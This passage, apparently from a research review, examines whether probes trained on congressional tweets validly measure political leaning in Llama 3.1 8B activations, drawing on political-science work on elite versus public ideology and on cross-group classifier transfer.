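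Some of the overlap comes from procedural language. The phrase "unanimous consent" is among the 20 most useful features for predicting voting score, religion, sex and race. It is typical of the Senate, which had few women and few members of racial minorities, so these classifiers were partly detecting which chamber the speaker was in.

The low figures for party are hard to believe, so they offer little reassurance about probes trained on party labels. Argamon and Dunn divided the voting scores into a low and a high half, and this division matches party for about 96 percent of members. Two labels this similar should have nearly the same useful features, but the correlation between the two sets of features was only 0.29. The most useful feature for party was variation in word length, which removed 0.89 of a possible 1 bit of uncertainty. That feature alone should nearly identify a speaker's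 party, yet the full classifier barely beat guessing on the test speeches. A difference in how the text was prepared seems a more likely explanation than a difference in how the parties speak.

Gentzkow and colleagues provide firmer evidence that personal traits also matter for party. Their estimate of partisanship rose when they removed their adjustments for state, region, sex and the other characteristics, and fell when they instead allowed for each speaker's individual habits. Partisanship still rose steeply after the 1990s in every version, so these traits explain only part of the difference between the parties.

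A probe trained without such adjustments can use all of it. In Argamon and Dunn's data, 95 percent of the African American members were Democrats. If the probe learned to associate features of their language with Democrats, it would also tend to give a Democratic score to a Black conservative who writes similarly, whatever that person thinks about taxes or abortion.

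## Campaign style and register

Members of Congress, or the staff who write for them, post messages as part of their work, and the messages follow the conventions of that work. A probe trained on party labels can learn any difference in how the two parties follow those conventions.

### What congressional messages are for

In *Measuring Partisanship and Representation in Online Congressional Communications*, Kistner, Heseltine and colleagues (2025) collected about 4.7 million tweets, 2.4 million Facebook posts and 184,000 email newsletters that members of Congress sent between 2009 and 2022. They hand-coded thousands of messages by purpose and trained classifiers to label the rest. A message can have several purposes, and 71 percent of the tweets have at least one of the six in the table. Many of the remaining tweets are holiday wishes or congratulations. The last column, calculated from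 their regression estimates, compares each kind of tweet with the same member's other tweets in the same Congress.

| Purpose | Example | Retweets |
|---|---|---|
| Position-taking | Rents are too high and Congress should do more | +34% |
| Attack on the other party | President Biden's budget will bring taxes and debt | +80% |
| Credit-claiming | The member is cosponsoring a bill on equal pay | −13% |
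| Constituent service | The district office closed over 1,000 cases this year | −19% |
| Advertising | An invitation to subscribe to a newsletter | −17% |
| Bipartisanship | An appeal for a tax reform both parties can support | −4% |

Few of these purposes apply to a conversation with a chatbot, since a user has no district office or newsletter and a prompt can't be retweeted. Position-taking is the most common purpose and the closest to what a researcher studying ideology wants to measure.

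Attacks rose from 5–10 percent of messages in the early 2010s to 15–20 percent by the end of 2022, and position-taking rose from 40–55 percent to 55–60 percent. Democrats caused the sharp rise in attacks after the 2016 election, and Republicans attacked more once Joe Biden had won the presidency. This pattern fits the earlier evidence on party status. *Affective Representation in Congress* (2026) likewise concludes that belonging to the president's party influences the emotions lawmakers express. But Republicans also attacked more under Biden than they had under Barack Obama, so being in opposition can't explain the whole increase. Tam's tweets begin in September 2016, so almost all of them come from the more hostile years.

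Tone does give some information about how a politician works. Kistner and colleagues found that members who cosponsor more bills from the other party attack it less. When the other party's share of the bills a member cosponsors is 10 percentage points higher, the share of the member's messages that are attacks is 3 to 4 points lower. A probe that detects hostility is therefore detecting something real about legislators, though not their position on any issue.

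They also scored how strongly each message's words identify its author's party, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap between the parties on Twitter grew from 0.46 in 2011 to 0.77 in 2022, and they attribute most of the growth to Republicans. A draft from five months earlier, *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025), attributed it almost entirely to Democrats. The final version fits its word model separately for each Congress, which may explain the reversal. Whatever the reason, the choice of method heavily affects which party seems to have changed its language.

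According to *Cross Platform Partisan Positioning in Congressional Speech*, the parties are easy to tell apart in every venue, but a member's position relative to the rest of the party often changes from one venue to another. The same member can sound moderate in newsletters and like a hardliner on Twitter. The difference must come from the audience, the format or the choice of subject, and a probe trained only on tweets cannot account for it.

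Kistner and colleagues also suggest that formality may signal party, because education increasingly divides American voters. Tam's follow-up paper found a kind of formal writing that looks Republican, although one might expect formal writing to look Democratic because college graduates have moved toward the Democrats.

### Republican scores and balanced answers

*The Neutral Mask* compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta trained the base version only to predict text, then trained the Instruct version further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Tam calls this second stage alignment training. She gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences on contested issues, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak, and projected the layer-18 activations onto the direction of her tweet probe.

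| | Lowest | Average | Highest | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, base | −0.500 | 0.101 | 1.253 | 0.235 |
| Prompts, Instruct | −0.011 | 0.169 | 0.388 | 0.070 |
| Democratic tweets, Instruct | | −0.086 | | 0.073 |
| Republican tweets, Instruct | | 0.080 | | 0.097 |

Nearly all the Instruct model's scores are on the Republican side. The average prompt scores 0.169, which is 0.92 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet (mean 0.080, standard deviation 0.097). If Republican tweets' scores are normally distributed, the average prompt scores higher than about 82 percent of them.

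The answers show no such lean. The Instruct model's answer on abortion access called it "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments on both sides. Its answer on the Heritage Foundation described a conservative think tank, while the base model's text was written in the foundation's own voice. Tam reports that all 84 answers were neutral, apparently based on her own reading. She adds that studies finding a left-wing lean in chatbots usually make the model agree or disagree with a statement, which rules out a balanced reply.

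Tam scored the prompts, before the model had written anything, so the scores don't strictly contradict the answers. Testing how the probe treats balanced prose would require scoring the finished answers.

Tam attributes the narrower range of the Instruct scores to alignment training, but the format of the prompts may also have contributed. Given the words "Medicare for All would", the Instruct model began a new sentence explaining the proposal. That suggests she used its chat format, which adds the same markers to the end of every prompt. If she also took the activation at the last token, as she had for tweets, she measured the activation at the same marker 84 times, which would make the scores similar. They would also be hard to compare with scores from tweets, which have no such markers. Tam doesn't describe the format, but giving both versions the same plain text would show whether the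 format contributed.

### Where the 0.169 comes from

To explain the offset, Tam returned to her sparse autoencoder. Multiplying each term of its sum by the probe direction splits the score in the same way:

w·h = w·b + Σ zᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·ε

Here b is the autoencoder's constant (the decoder bias), zᵢ is the activity of feature i, dᵢ is that feature's direction, and ε is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

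| Part of the average Instruct score | Value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder bias | 0.114 | 68% |
| Features | 0.041 | 24% |
| Error | 0.013 | 8% |

Tam trained the autoencoder on the congressional tweets, and she interprets the 0.114 as the place where those tweets fall on the partisan axis. Her own averages contradict this if all the scores are on one scale. If a share p of the tweets is Republican, the average tweet scores

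0.080p − 0.086(1 − p)

which cannot exceed 0.080, even if every tweet is Republican. To reach 0.114, p would have to be 1.20.

Under the equation, the decoder bias would equal the average tweet's score only if the features and errors averaged zero across the tweets. With equal numbers of tweets from each party, the average tweet scores −0.003, so the features and errors would have to contribute −0.117 on average. On the prompts they contribute 0.054. The decoder bias makes up 68 percent of the prompts' score, but it is the same for tweets and prompts, so it couldn't explain any of the difference between them.

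Alternatively, the tweets and prompts may be on different scales, and the steering results give some reason to suspect this. A step of 6 along a direction of length 1 should change the score by 6, but Tam reports a change of 12 for the probe direction. Feature 32143 has an alignment of 0.027 with the probe, so a step of 6 along it should change the score by 0.16, but she reports 0.44. A longer probe direction could explain the first discrepancy, but it could explain the second only if its length differed between the two calculations.

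If Tam subtracted the average tweet activation before scoring the tweets, but not before scoring the prompts, the parties' averages would lie on either side of zero, as they do, and 0.114 could be the average she subtracted. Her account of the decoder bias would then be correct, but the prompts' comparable average would be 0.169 − 0.114 = 0.055. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation below the average Republican tweet, rather than 0.9 standard deviations above it. The prompts would still be closer to the Republican average than to the Democratic one, so the direction of the offset is more certain than its size.

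### A feature for numbered lists

The features' net contribution of 0.041 is the difference between two much larger totals. On a typical prompt, about 34 features push the score toward the Republicans by a total of 0.232, and about 30 push it toward the Democrats by 0.191. Feature 32143 adds about 0.03, more than any other feature on 83 of the 84 prompts. Tam reports this as 79 percent of the features' contribution, but that is a percentage of the net 0.041. The feature accounts for 14 percent of the total push toward the Republicans.

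Tam examined the tweets that activate feature 32143 most strongly. They cover civil rights, Chinese military spending, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and other subjects, but share a format of numbered items, lettered sub-points, and citations of sources and statistics. Republicans wrote 18 of them and Democrats wrote two. She concludes that the feature represents a formal register, which alignment training encourages and which Republicans happened to use more in this collection of tweets.

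If she is right, a difference in style between the parties' tweets can look like a political leaning in new text. The effect of this one feature, 0.03, is about a fifth of the distance between the average Democratic and Republican tweets, assuming both are measured on the same scale. Pasting in a numbered list of sources for a school essay could shift a user's score by that much, whatever the essay argues.

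Two papers independently support the claim that aligned models prefer formal prose. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), three models revised people's essays, cutting pronouns by 40 to 60 percent and increasing adjectives by 57 to 90 percent. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) cites experiments in which a version of Llama without instruction training wrote much more like people. Neither paper examines feature 32143.

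The evidence about the feature itself is weaker, because it comes from only twenty tweets and Tam doesn't report how many people wrote them. One or two Republicans who habitually number their points could have written most of the 18 Republican tweets. Many senators' tweets are also missing digits, so numbered lists probably survive better in the rest of the collection. If the rest contains more Republicans, numbering would look Republican even if both parties numbered their points equally often.

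The prompts are also short fragments without lists or citations, so the feature must be responding to something else in them. It may reflect the model preparing to give a structured answer, as Tam's account implies, or it may respond to the chat markers. Feature 32143 was the largest contributor on every prompt except the steak prompt, yet the model answered that one with a numbered list, which is weak evidence against the first explanation.

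Different kinds of formal writing push the score toward different parties. Tam labels another feature, 9202, "institutional voice", and it pushes toward the Democrats. Steps of equal length change the score by −1.16 along feature 9202 and by 0.44 along feature 32143. The probe evidently has no simple rule that formal means Republican, so it is hard to predict how it will score a lawyer's letter or a student's report.

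### Steering the two versions

Tam argues that the offset can't reflect policy, because the five features with recognizable political themes were at zero in the Instruct model on all 84 prompts. In the base model they were sometimes active. But only 64 features can be active at once, so a feature at zero may have been too weak to be among them, and the zeros don't show that the model had no information about policy.

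She next added feature directions to both versions' layer-18 activations while they completed 12 prompts. She tested two features she classes as policy, three she classes as register, and the full probe direction.

| Direction | Tam's description | Change in score for a step of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Policy: attacks on Biden | 1.46 |
| 19268 | Policy: progressive advocacy | −1.28 |
| 25717 | Register: energy, taxes and spending | 1.29 |
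| 9202 | Register: institutional voice | −1.16 |
| 32143 | Register: formal discourse | 0.44 |
| Full probe | | 12.00 |

The changes are the same for both versions because they depend only on the angle between each direction and the probe, regardless of what the model writes. Two of the three register features change the score nearly as much as the policy features do. The classification is debatable, though, because energy, taxes and spending sound more like topics than a register.

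The generated text did differ between the base and Instruct models. The base model called diversity programs in the federal government "a joke" with feature 9036 added and a moral imperative with feature 19268 added. In both cases, the Instruct model described what the programs are meant to do. Neither model's advice on steak changed noticeably. Tam concludes that alignment training leaves the partisan directions in place but stops them from affecting the output.

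The abortion example is weaker because the base model wrote that access should be "a right, not a privilege" both with feature 19268 added and without steering. The printed examples also cover only the two policy features, so they don't show whether feature 32143 produces numbered lists, which would be the most direct test of Tam's interpretation. They don't include text from steering along the full probe direction either. When Tam steered the Instruct model along that direction in her first paper, some of its positions reversed, so the direction can't be completely unrelated to the model's political positions.

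Tam also cautions that a base-model score has no established partisan meaning, because she trained the probe only on the Instruct model's activations. The base model scores 1.253 on a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, about 12 standard deviations above the average Republican tweet, which suggests that its activations don't fit the probe's scale. A fair comparison would need a second probe trained on the base model. This problem doesn't affect the generated text, although any difference in prompt format would.

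### Format in another probe

A study of a different concept shows that a probe can rely almost entirely on format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) used the same Instruct model and kind of probe as Tam, and trained the probe to distinguish test questions from ordinary requests to a chatbot. When another model rewrote ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions and similar exercises, the probe classified 94.5 percent of the rewritten requests as tests. Rewriting ordinary requests in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect.

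After training on examples in which format no longer predicted the label, the probe misclassified only 7.2 percent of the rewritten requests. Some of this improvement may come from recognizing the datasets, since the conversational "test" items all came from a single dialogue collection, but the first probe clearly failed either way.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found a similar weakness in a widely used set of test questions and user requests. Surface form alone largely separates the questions from the requests, so even a direction built to contain no information about testing reproduces a substantial part of the published scores. The paper's other main result is that, with the same four models and the same task text, changing only the description of ordinary use in the prompts used to build a direction moved the correlation between the probe's score and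 model size from 0.94 to −0.82.

Tam's 84 prompts are all unfinished sentences, so questions or requests might produce a different offset. By the tenth message of a conversation, much of the text before the user's latest message is the chatbot's own answers, often with headings and numbered points. The activations on the user's latest message also depend on that earlier text, so even if a probe is applied only to that message, its score may partly reflect how the chatbot writes.

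## How politicians' politics differ from the public's

Even if chatbot users wrote exactly like members of Congress, their opinions on different issues might be correlated differently. A member's position on gun control usually predicts the member's position on taxes, and a probe trained on congressional speech can use that correlation. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how well a voter's position on one issue predicts the voter's position on another.

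### Constraint

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, called this kind of connection "constraint", meaning how well you can predict a person's other attitudes from one you already know. Someone who opposes expanding Social Security, for example, probably also opposes federal aid to education and steeply progressive taxes. Converse thought that logic seldom produces such combinations. Instead, a few people put them together, and others absorb them as packages if they follow politics closely enough, which many people don't. In his time, American adults who wanted more government welfare services also tended to be more insistent on cutting taxes.

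To measure constraint, Converse compared candidates for Congress in 1958 with a national sample from the same year. Both groups answered questions on four domestic issues, including jobs and housing, and three foreign ones. The table gives the average strength of association between answers, ignoring its sign, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

| Average association | Candidates | Public |
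|---|---|---|
| Among domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Among foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between issues and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The gap between candidates and the public is even wider for some individual pairs of issues. Between jobs and federal housing, the coefficient was 0.59 for candidates and 0.08 for the public. On the standard interpretation of such coefficients, when two candidates disagreed on both issues, the one further left on jobs was also further left on housing about 80 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for two members of the public. A probe that had learned from candidates to treat the two positions as one would do little better than chance at predicting a voter's view on housing from their view on jobs.

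The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because Converse had to adjust the questions to suit each group. On one foreign policy issue, the candidates gave their views on military aid, while the public gave theirs on keeping American soldiers abroad.

Converse also sorted people's answers to a 1956 survey, given in their own words, by how they judged the parties and candidates. Only 2.5 percent relied on an abstract scale such as liberal to conservative, and another 9 percent mentioned one without depending on it much. The largest group, 42 percent, talked about which social groups a party would help or hurt. Another 24 percent mostly credited or blamed a party for war, peace, prosperity or depression, and 22.5 percent mentioned no policy at all. Some in this last group felt loyal to a party but admitted they did not know what it stood for.

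These answers are closer to what a chatbot user might write than ticked survey boxes are. They also show that a voter can identify with a party without using any of its phrases. A probe that had learned party rhetoric would not respond to such a voter's messages, however reliably the voter supported the party.

When Converse's team interviewed the same people again in 1960, 37 percent could not say what "liberal" and "conservative" meant. About 17 percent gave a broad meaning, and most of the others who understood the words thought they were about spending or saving public money.

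The electorate has changed a great deal since then, and measured constraint had already risen by the 1970s. But Rapoport (1978) cites other researchers who attributed the rise to changes in the survey questions. He also notes that the share of people who judged politics in non-ideological terms was about the same in 1968 as in 1956. Donald Kinder and Nathan Kalmoe argue in *Neither Liberal nor Conservative* (2017) that Converse's conclusion still holds nearly as well as when he wrote. According to LSU's announcement of a panel on the book, true liberals and conservatives are a distinct minority, found only among people deeply engaged in politics.

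### What people call themselves and what they favor

Christopher Ellis and James Stimson distinguish symbolic ideology, the label people choose for themselves, from operational ideology, the policies they favor. Americans' policy preferences are consistently more liberal than their labels, so a substantial number of people call themselves conservative while supporting liberal policies.

A recent survey shows the size of the difference. Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2025), in *A political spectrograph*, asked 508 people, chosen to resemble the US population, to place themselves on a scale from −50 (liberal) to 50 (conservative). The same people also rated their agreement with ten policy positions. Averaging these ratings gives a second score on the same scale, and the line that best predicts it is

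policy score = 0.52 × self-placement − 8.0

At 16, which the scale marks as "somewhat conservative", the line gives a policy score of 0.3, almost exactly neutral. Someone who chooses "very conservative", at 32, has an expected policy score of only 8.6. The zero point depends on which ten positions the researchers chose, and bolder liberal proposals would have made everyone look more conservative. But the direction of the difference agrees with decades of earlier surveys.

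The label still accounts for 61 percent of the variance in the policy scores, but it is less informative on some issues than on others. People across the spectrum broadly agreed with the liberal position on global trade, yet when asked to place themselves on a liberal–conservative scale for trade, they gave answers close to their general label. Conservatives also disagreed with one another more than liberals did about abortion, wealth inequality and corporate regulation.

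Participants in Sabin-Miller and colleagues' study largely agreed on how liberal or conservative various political statements were, and knowing the speaker's identity made little difference. The researchers suggest that many people understand the liberal-conservative scale but use it like a foreign language, forming opinions in some other way and then translating them into the terms that politicians use. If so, a voter might recognize a conservative argument as easily as a senator does without having used it to form any opinion. A probe that identifies conservative arguments would then detect something real and widely understood, but not necessarily how the author thinks.

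### Noise, sorting and mixed views

The strongest challenge to Converse concerns measurement error. People misread questions, hesitate between answers and click carelessly, which weakens the correlations between their answers on different issues even if their underlying views are consistent. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder found in 2008 that voters look much more ideological when researchers combine many questions instead of relying on one (cited in Lewis and Tausanovitch, 2013, *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*).

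An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose that people's true views on economic and social policy have a correlation of 0.6, and that only 40 percent of the variance in answers to any one question reflects those views (a reliability of 0.4). A single economic question and a single social one will then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The average of k questions on the same subject has a reliability of

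kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the reliability of one question. With ten questions on each subject, it rises to 0.87 and the observed correlation to 0.52. These two correlations are close to Converse's figures for domestic issues, 0.23 and 0.53. His gap could therefore have arisen even if voters were as consistent as candidates but answered single questions much less reliably.

Surveys that ask the same people the same questions more than once can test this explanation, because random errors change between surveys while real opinions mostly persist. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), replying to the article *Moderates*, cite a 2018 analysis of such surveys by Lauderdale, Chris Hanretty and Nick Vivyan. In that analysis, people's position on a liberal–conservative scale accounts for only about 25 percent of the stable variation in their opinions. The rest comes from lasting views on particular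 issues, such as a conservative's long-standing support for abortion rights.

This result partly supports both sides. Ordinary people have more real opinions than their answers to single questions suggest, but most of the stable part of those opinions doesn't lie on one axis. Averaging a probe's scores over many of a user's messages could remove noise, as averaging answers to survey questions does, but it would not make the user's views one-dimensional.

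Since the 1990s, liberals have increasingly become Democrats and conservatives Republicans, a change called partisan sorting. Sabin-Miller and colleagues write that party and liberal–conservative identity are now more closely aligned than at any time in recent history. This makes party membership a better guide to a voter's opinions than it was in 1958, but it doesn't necessarily make those opinions more consistent with each other. If every conservative Democrat and liberal Republican switched parties, the correlation between party and each issue would rise, but the correlations between issues would stay the same because nobody would have changed an opinion. Researchers disagree about how much of the sorting came from voters choosing a party that matched their views and how much from voters adopting their party's views.

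The disagreement about constraint has recently focused on people who give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. They could hold mild views on every issue, or strong views that point in different directions. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Moderates*, tried to separate these cases using 285,485 survey responses. Their statistical model has three types of people:

| Type | Chance of answering yes to question j | Estimated share |
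|---|---|---|
| Views fit one liberal–conservative axis | Λ(βⱼ(x − αⱼ)), where x is the person's position | 72.8% |
| Genuine views that don't fit the axis | λⱼ, the same for everyone of this type | About 1 in 5 |
| Inattentive | ½ | 6.5% |

Researchers also use the first formula for roll-call votes. It predicts that a centrist will answer some questions liberally and others conservatively, in an orderly pattern. For example, a centrist would oppose both abolishing the minimum wage and raising it to $15 an hour, while an inattentive person would support both proposals about a quarter of the time. Because the answers of a high share of people fit the first formula, Fowler and colleagues conclude that many apparent moderates really are in the middle.

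Broockman and Lauderdale object to the type in the second row of the table. Because λⱼ is the same for everyone of that type, it can describe only one pattern of unusual views. If it describes people who are liberal on economics and conservative on social questions, it can't also describe people with the opposite combination, and the model tends to classify them as centrists. Geometrically, the first type is a line and the second is a point, and most people will be closer to a line than to a point.

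In a test with simulated voters whose views in 15 policy areas were completely unrelated, the model assigned three quarters of them to the liberal–conservative axis. When all the simulated people came from a single type and the correlations between questions matched those in the real surveys, the model produced about the same shares as in those surveys. The 72.8 percent is therefore not a reliable estimate of how many Americans think along one axis.

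That doesn't prove the true share is low. Broockman and Lauderdale cite estimates that a single dimension explains about 30 percent of the variation in opinions. This is a share of variation, not of people, so it doesn't directly contradict the 72.8 percent. More directly, only 18 percent of voters want a policy between those of the two parties on a typical issue. People with mixed views were no more likely to want such a policy than consistent liberals or conservatives.

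Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Morris (2026) describes an experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which voters had complete information about the candidates. Candidates who moved to the "elite middle" on the issues improved their vote margin by only one to two percentage points. The gain may be small because voters in the middle want different things from one another, or because most people vote for their party whatever its candidate proposes.

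A probe score near zero, like a moderate survey score, could come from a user with mild opinions or from one with strong opinions that cancel out.

### Placing legislators and voters on one scale

Finding out whether voters are more moderate than their representatives requires placing both groups on the same scale, since lower constraint among voters doesn't by itself show that they are. Bafumi and Herron (2010) did this in *Leapfrog Representation and Extremism*, using a 2006 survey that asked voters to take positions on bills Congress had voted on. The shared bills made the two groups comparable, much as shared questions make two school tests comparable.

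Bafumi and Herron found that very few voters were more extreme than a House member of their own party who represented them. In the Congress of 2005–06, this was true of 4.1 percent of Democratic voters and 8.7 percent of Republican voters. Every Democratic representative from California was more liberal than the state's median Democratic voter, and every Republican representative was more conservative than the state's median Republican voter. The survey overrepresented educated people and probably also the politically engaged. They argue that such people tend to be more extreme, so a better sample would have made the gap larger.

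Their voter scores also had a correlation of 0.77 with party identification, far above Converse's 0.11 for single issues in 1958. Sorting probably explains part of the difference, but the two figures are not comparable. The voter scores combine many answers, including approval of President George W. Bush, which is partly a question about party. The statistical model also started each voter from a position based on self-described ideology.

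The bridge works only if voters and legislators with the same views respond to a bill in the same way, so that α and β in the roll-call formula are equal for both groups. This is doubtful, because a legislator votes with advice from staff and under pressure from party leaders, while someone taking a survey makes a quick judgment from a short description.

A difference in β alone can make voters look more moderate than they are. Suppose that for one bill α is 0 for everyone, but β is 4 for legislators and 1 for voters, whose answers are less predictable. At a true position of 0.5, a legislator votes yea 88 percent of the time and a voter 62 percent. An analyst who assumed a β of 4 for both groups would place these voters at 0.125, a quarter of their true distance from the center. A joint model would instead estimate one β from both groups, so the error would be smaller but in the same direction.

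Lewis and Tausanovitch tested the assumption of equal parameters on two datasets from earlier studies and rejected it with great confidence. Moving the two groups a long way toward or away from each other worsened the model's fit less than imposing the assumption did. Anyone who accepts the assumption would therefore also have to accept a wide range of distances between voters and legislators. *(How) Can We Estimate the Ideology of Citizens and Political Elites* (Jessee 2016) also examined how sensitive such comparisons are to modeling choices and data.

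Joint scaling doesn't always show a wide gap between voters and politicians. *Using Joint Scaling Methods to Study Ideology and Representation* applies it to Latin America and attributes most of the apparent gap there to measurement error in earlier studies.

Matsusaka (2025) compares politicians and the public without a scale, by matching a state legislator's vote on a law with the votes of that legislator's constituents on the same law in a referendum. This method can show that a legislator agrees with constituents on one issue and disagrees on another, which a single position on an axis would hide.

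Applying a congressional probe to ordinary users means giving a phrase the same weight whoever writes it, which relies on an assumption similar to the one behind joint scaling. A member of Congress who says "death tax" has probably followed the party's advice on wording, while a voter may just have heard the phrase on the news. If the phrase is weaker evidence of a voter's opinion than of a member's, the probe will give it too much weight for voters.

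### What the public talks about

Surveys ask everyone about the same issues, but a probe's data cover only what people choose to mention. *Who Leads?* (Barberá, Casas and colleagues, 2019) compared the topics of tweets by members of Congress in 2013 and 2014 with those of four groups of American Twitter users. The first was a random sample of about 25,000 accounts. The second, the "attentive public", was 10,000 users who followed at least one of five major news outlets. The other two were groups of 10,000 party supporters, who followed at least three members of Congress from one party and none from the other.

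They used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to identify 46 political issues. The table shows how closely each group matched each party in Congress in how it divided its attention among these issues.

| Correlation in issue attention | Random sample | Attentive public | Democratic supporters | Republican supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats in Congress | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
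| Republicans in Congress | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

Topics that reveal party in Congress are therefore likely to reveal it among users who follow several politicians, but they may be less informative about everyone else. The random sample can't show whether they are, because it includes supporters of both parties and the users' parties are unknown. Its similar correlations with Democrats and Republicans could hide a difference between ordinary Democratic and Republican voters.

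Some of the agreement between politicians and their supporters also comes from wording. The topic model initially split the 2013 government shutdown into Democratic and Republican topics because the parties used different words for it. Barberá and colleagues merged such pairs to avoid exaggerating how often politicians respond to their own side. But they kept the "Affordable Care Act" topic separate from several "Obamacare" topics. These topics cover different aspects of the same law, but they also use different names for it.

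To see who follows whom, they estimated how each group's attention to an issue changed over the 15 days after another group's attention to it rose by ten percentage points for one day. After such a rise among Republican supporters, both parties in Congress increased their cumulative attention by about 3 points. Republican supporters' attention rose by 0.75 points after the same rise among Democrats in Congress, and by 1.25 points after one among Republicans in Congress. Congress had almost no influence on what the random sample discussed, and they found little evidence that Congress followed the random sample.

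These estimates show which group moved first, but not whether one caused the other to move. Barberá and colleagues controlled for coverage by 36 large news organizations, but supporters could still have reacted to some other event before politicians did. A ten-point rise is also probably more unusual for supporters than for members of Congress, who devote more of their tweets to politics. Still, the results suggest that part of what looks like a party's own agenda comes from its most engaged followers, and that most people take little part in this exchange.

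The attentive public, and especially the random sample, paid less attention to every kind of political issue than politicians and their supporters did. The true difference may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers built the topics from congressional tweets. Someone who complains about a hospital bill without using Congress's vocabulary may not count as discussing health policy. However, the researchers reached similar conclusions when they rebuilt the topics from everyone's tweets.

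People who speak publicly about politics were unrepresentative even before social media. Converse estimated the makeup of a typical rally audience from the number of rallies people said they had attended in 1960. The people who understood ideological terms best were 6 percent of the electorate but more than 15 percent of the audience, while those who understood them least were 21 percent of the electorate but 1 percent of the audience. Strong party loyalty did not follow the same pattern, since independents outnumbered strong partisans among the most sophisticated people. A collection of political posts may therefore overrepresent people with consistent views and miss many loyal party voters.

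Politicians' campaign style is even less likely than their topics to appear in the public's speech. Four of the 46 issues in Barberá and colleagues' list are hashtag campaigns, including #MiddleClassFirst and #ObamacareInThreeWords. A chatbot user asking whether a new job will affect her health insurance has no reason to use such a slogan, whichever party she votes for.

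## Classifiers trained on politicians and tested on other people

A classifier trained on politicians should be less accurate on ordinary users' text if users hold less consistent opinions and seldom repeat politicians' slogans. Several research teams have measured this drop in accuracy. Most used classifiers based on counts of words and short phrases, which work on new authors only if those authors use the same words. A language model's activations may be similar for "my insulin costs too much" and "Congress must lower drug prices", although the two share no words. Probes could therefore transfer better than these older classifiers did.

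### Three groups of Twitter users

In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) compared politicians with two groups of other American users. The politicians were governors, senators and representatives, whose parties are public. Users in the "politically active" group stated an allegiance in their profiles, and Cohen and Ruths read the profiles to exclude people who mentioned a party only to attack it.

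The "politically modest" users were much harder to label. Cohen and Ruths began with 10,000 people whose profiles mentioned no party or partisan hashtag. From each person, they selected up to ten tweets containing a political hashtag that politicians in both parties used about equally, to avoid favoring people who sounded like politicians. For each of 1,500 of these users, five paid online workers each read the selected tweets and chose Republican, Democrat or unknown. A user entered the dataset if at least three workers chose the same party.

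| | Politicians | Active users | Modest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 397 | 1,837 | 262 |
| Source of the label | Official websites | The user's profile | Workers reading up to ten tweets |
| Accuracy within the group | 91% | 84% | 68% |
| Accuracy of always guessing the larger party | 51% | 53% | 60% |
| Overlap between Republican and Democratic topics | 37% | 48% | 61% |

The classifier was a support-vector machine that used each party's most distinctive words, phrases and hashtags, along with measures of activity such as how often a user retweets. Compared with always guessing the larger party, it eliminated about four fifths of the errors among politicians but only one fifth among modest users. It had few modest users to learn from, which may account for part of the difference. But it did worse on active users than on politicians, even though it had far more active users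 to learn from.

Errors in the labels could also lower the score for modest users. If the workers mislabeled 15 percent of these users at random, a measured accuracy of 68 percent would correspond to a true accuracy of about 76 percent. But the workers could only agree on people whose politics showed in ten tweets, and the dataset kept fewer than 3 percent of the original 10,000 users. The others would probably have been harder to classify.

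Cohen and Ruths also trained a classifier on each group and tested it on the other two, but their paper contradicts itself about the results. According to the introduction, the classifier trained on politicians was right about only 11 percent of modest users. That can't be correct for a choice between two parties, because reversing every answer would then give 89 percent, far better than the classifier trained on modest users themselves. The results table has much higher figures, but doesn't state whether the rows or the columns are the training groups:

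| | Politicians | Active users | Modest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 91% | 72% | 66% |
| Active users | 62% | 84% | 69% |
| Modest users | 54% | 57% | 68% |

The politician-trained classifier reached 66 percent on modest users if the table's rows are the training groups, or 54 percent if the columns are. Cohen and Ruths say each classifier did about equally badly on both of the other groups, which fits the first reading slightly better. But they also say the classifiers did worse than random guessing, which fits neither reading.

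The conclusion about transfer depends on whether the politician-trained classifier's accuracy on modest users is taken as 66 or 54 percent. If it is 66 percent, the classifier was only 2 points behind one trained on modest users, so nearly all of the drop from 91 percent occurred because modest users are hard to classify. If it is 54 percent, the classifier did worse than always guessing Democrat, and 14 of the 37 points it lost came from training on politicians instead of modest users.

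The useful features did differ between the groups. Only 9 percent of the features on either the politicians' or the modest users' list of most distinctive features were on both. If the lists were equally long, they shared about one in six of their features. But there were only 262 modest users, so some features must have made their list by chance, and the true overlap may be larger. The most common hashtags also show that the groups had few subjects in common. "#obamacare" ranked fifth among politicians, 128th among active users and 4,113th among modest users.

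### Congress, news sites and wikis

In *The Perils of Classifying Political Orientation From Text* (2017), Yan, Lavoie and Das tested how well classifiers trained on one kind of text work on another. They collected speeches from the Congressional Record for 2005 to 2014 and articles from the left-leaning site Salon and the right-leaning site Townhall. They also collected political entries from Conservapedia, a conservative alternative to Wikipedia, and RationalWiki, a liberal response to Conservapedia. Volunteers write both encyclopedias, so of the three collections, these entries are the closest to text by ordinary people, though the volunteers are very political.

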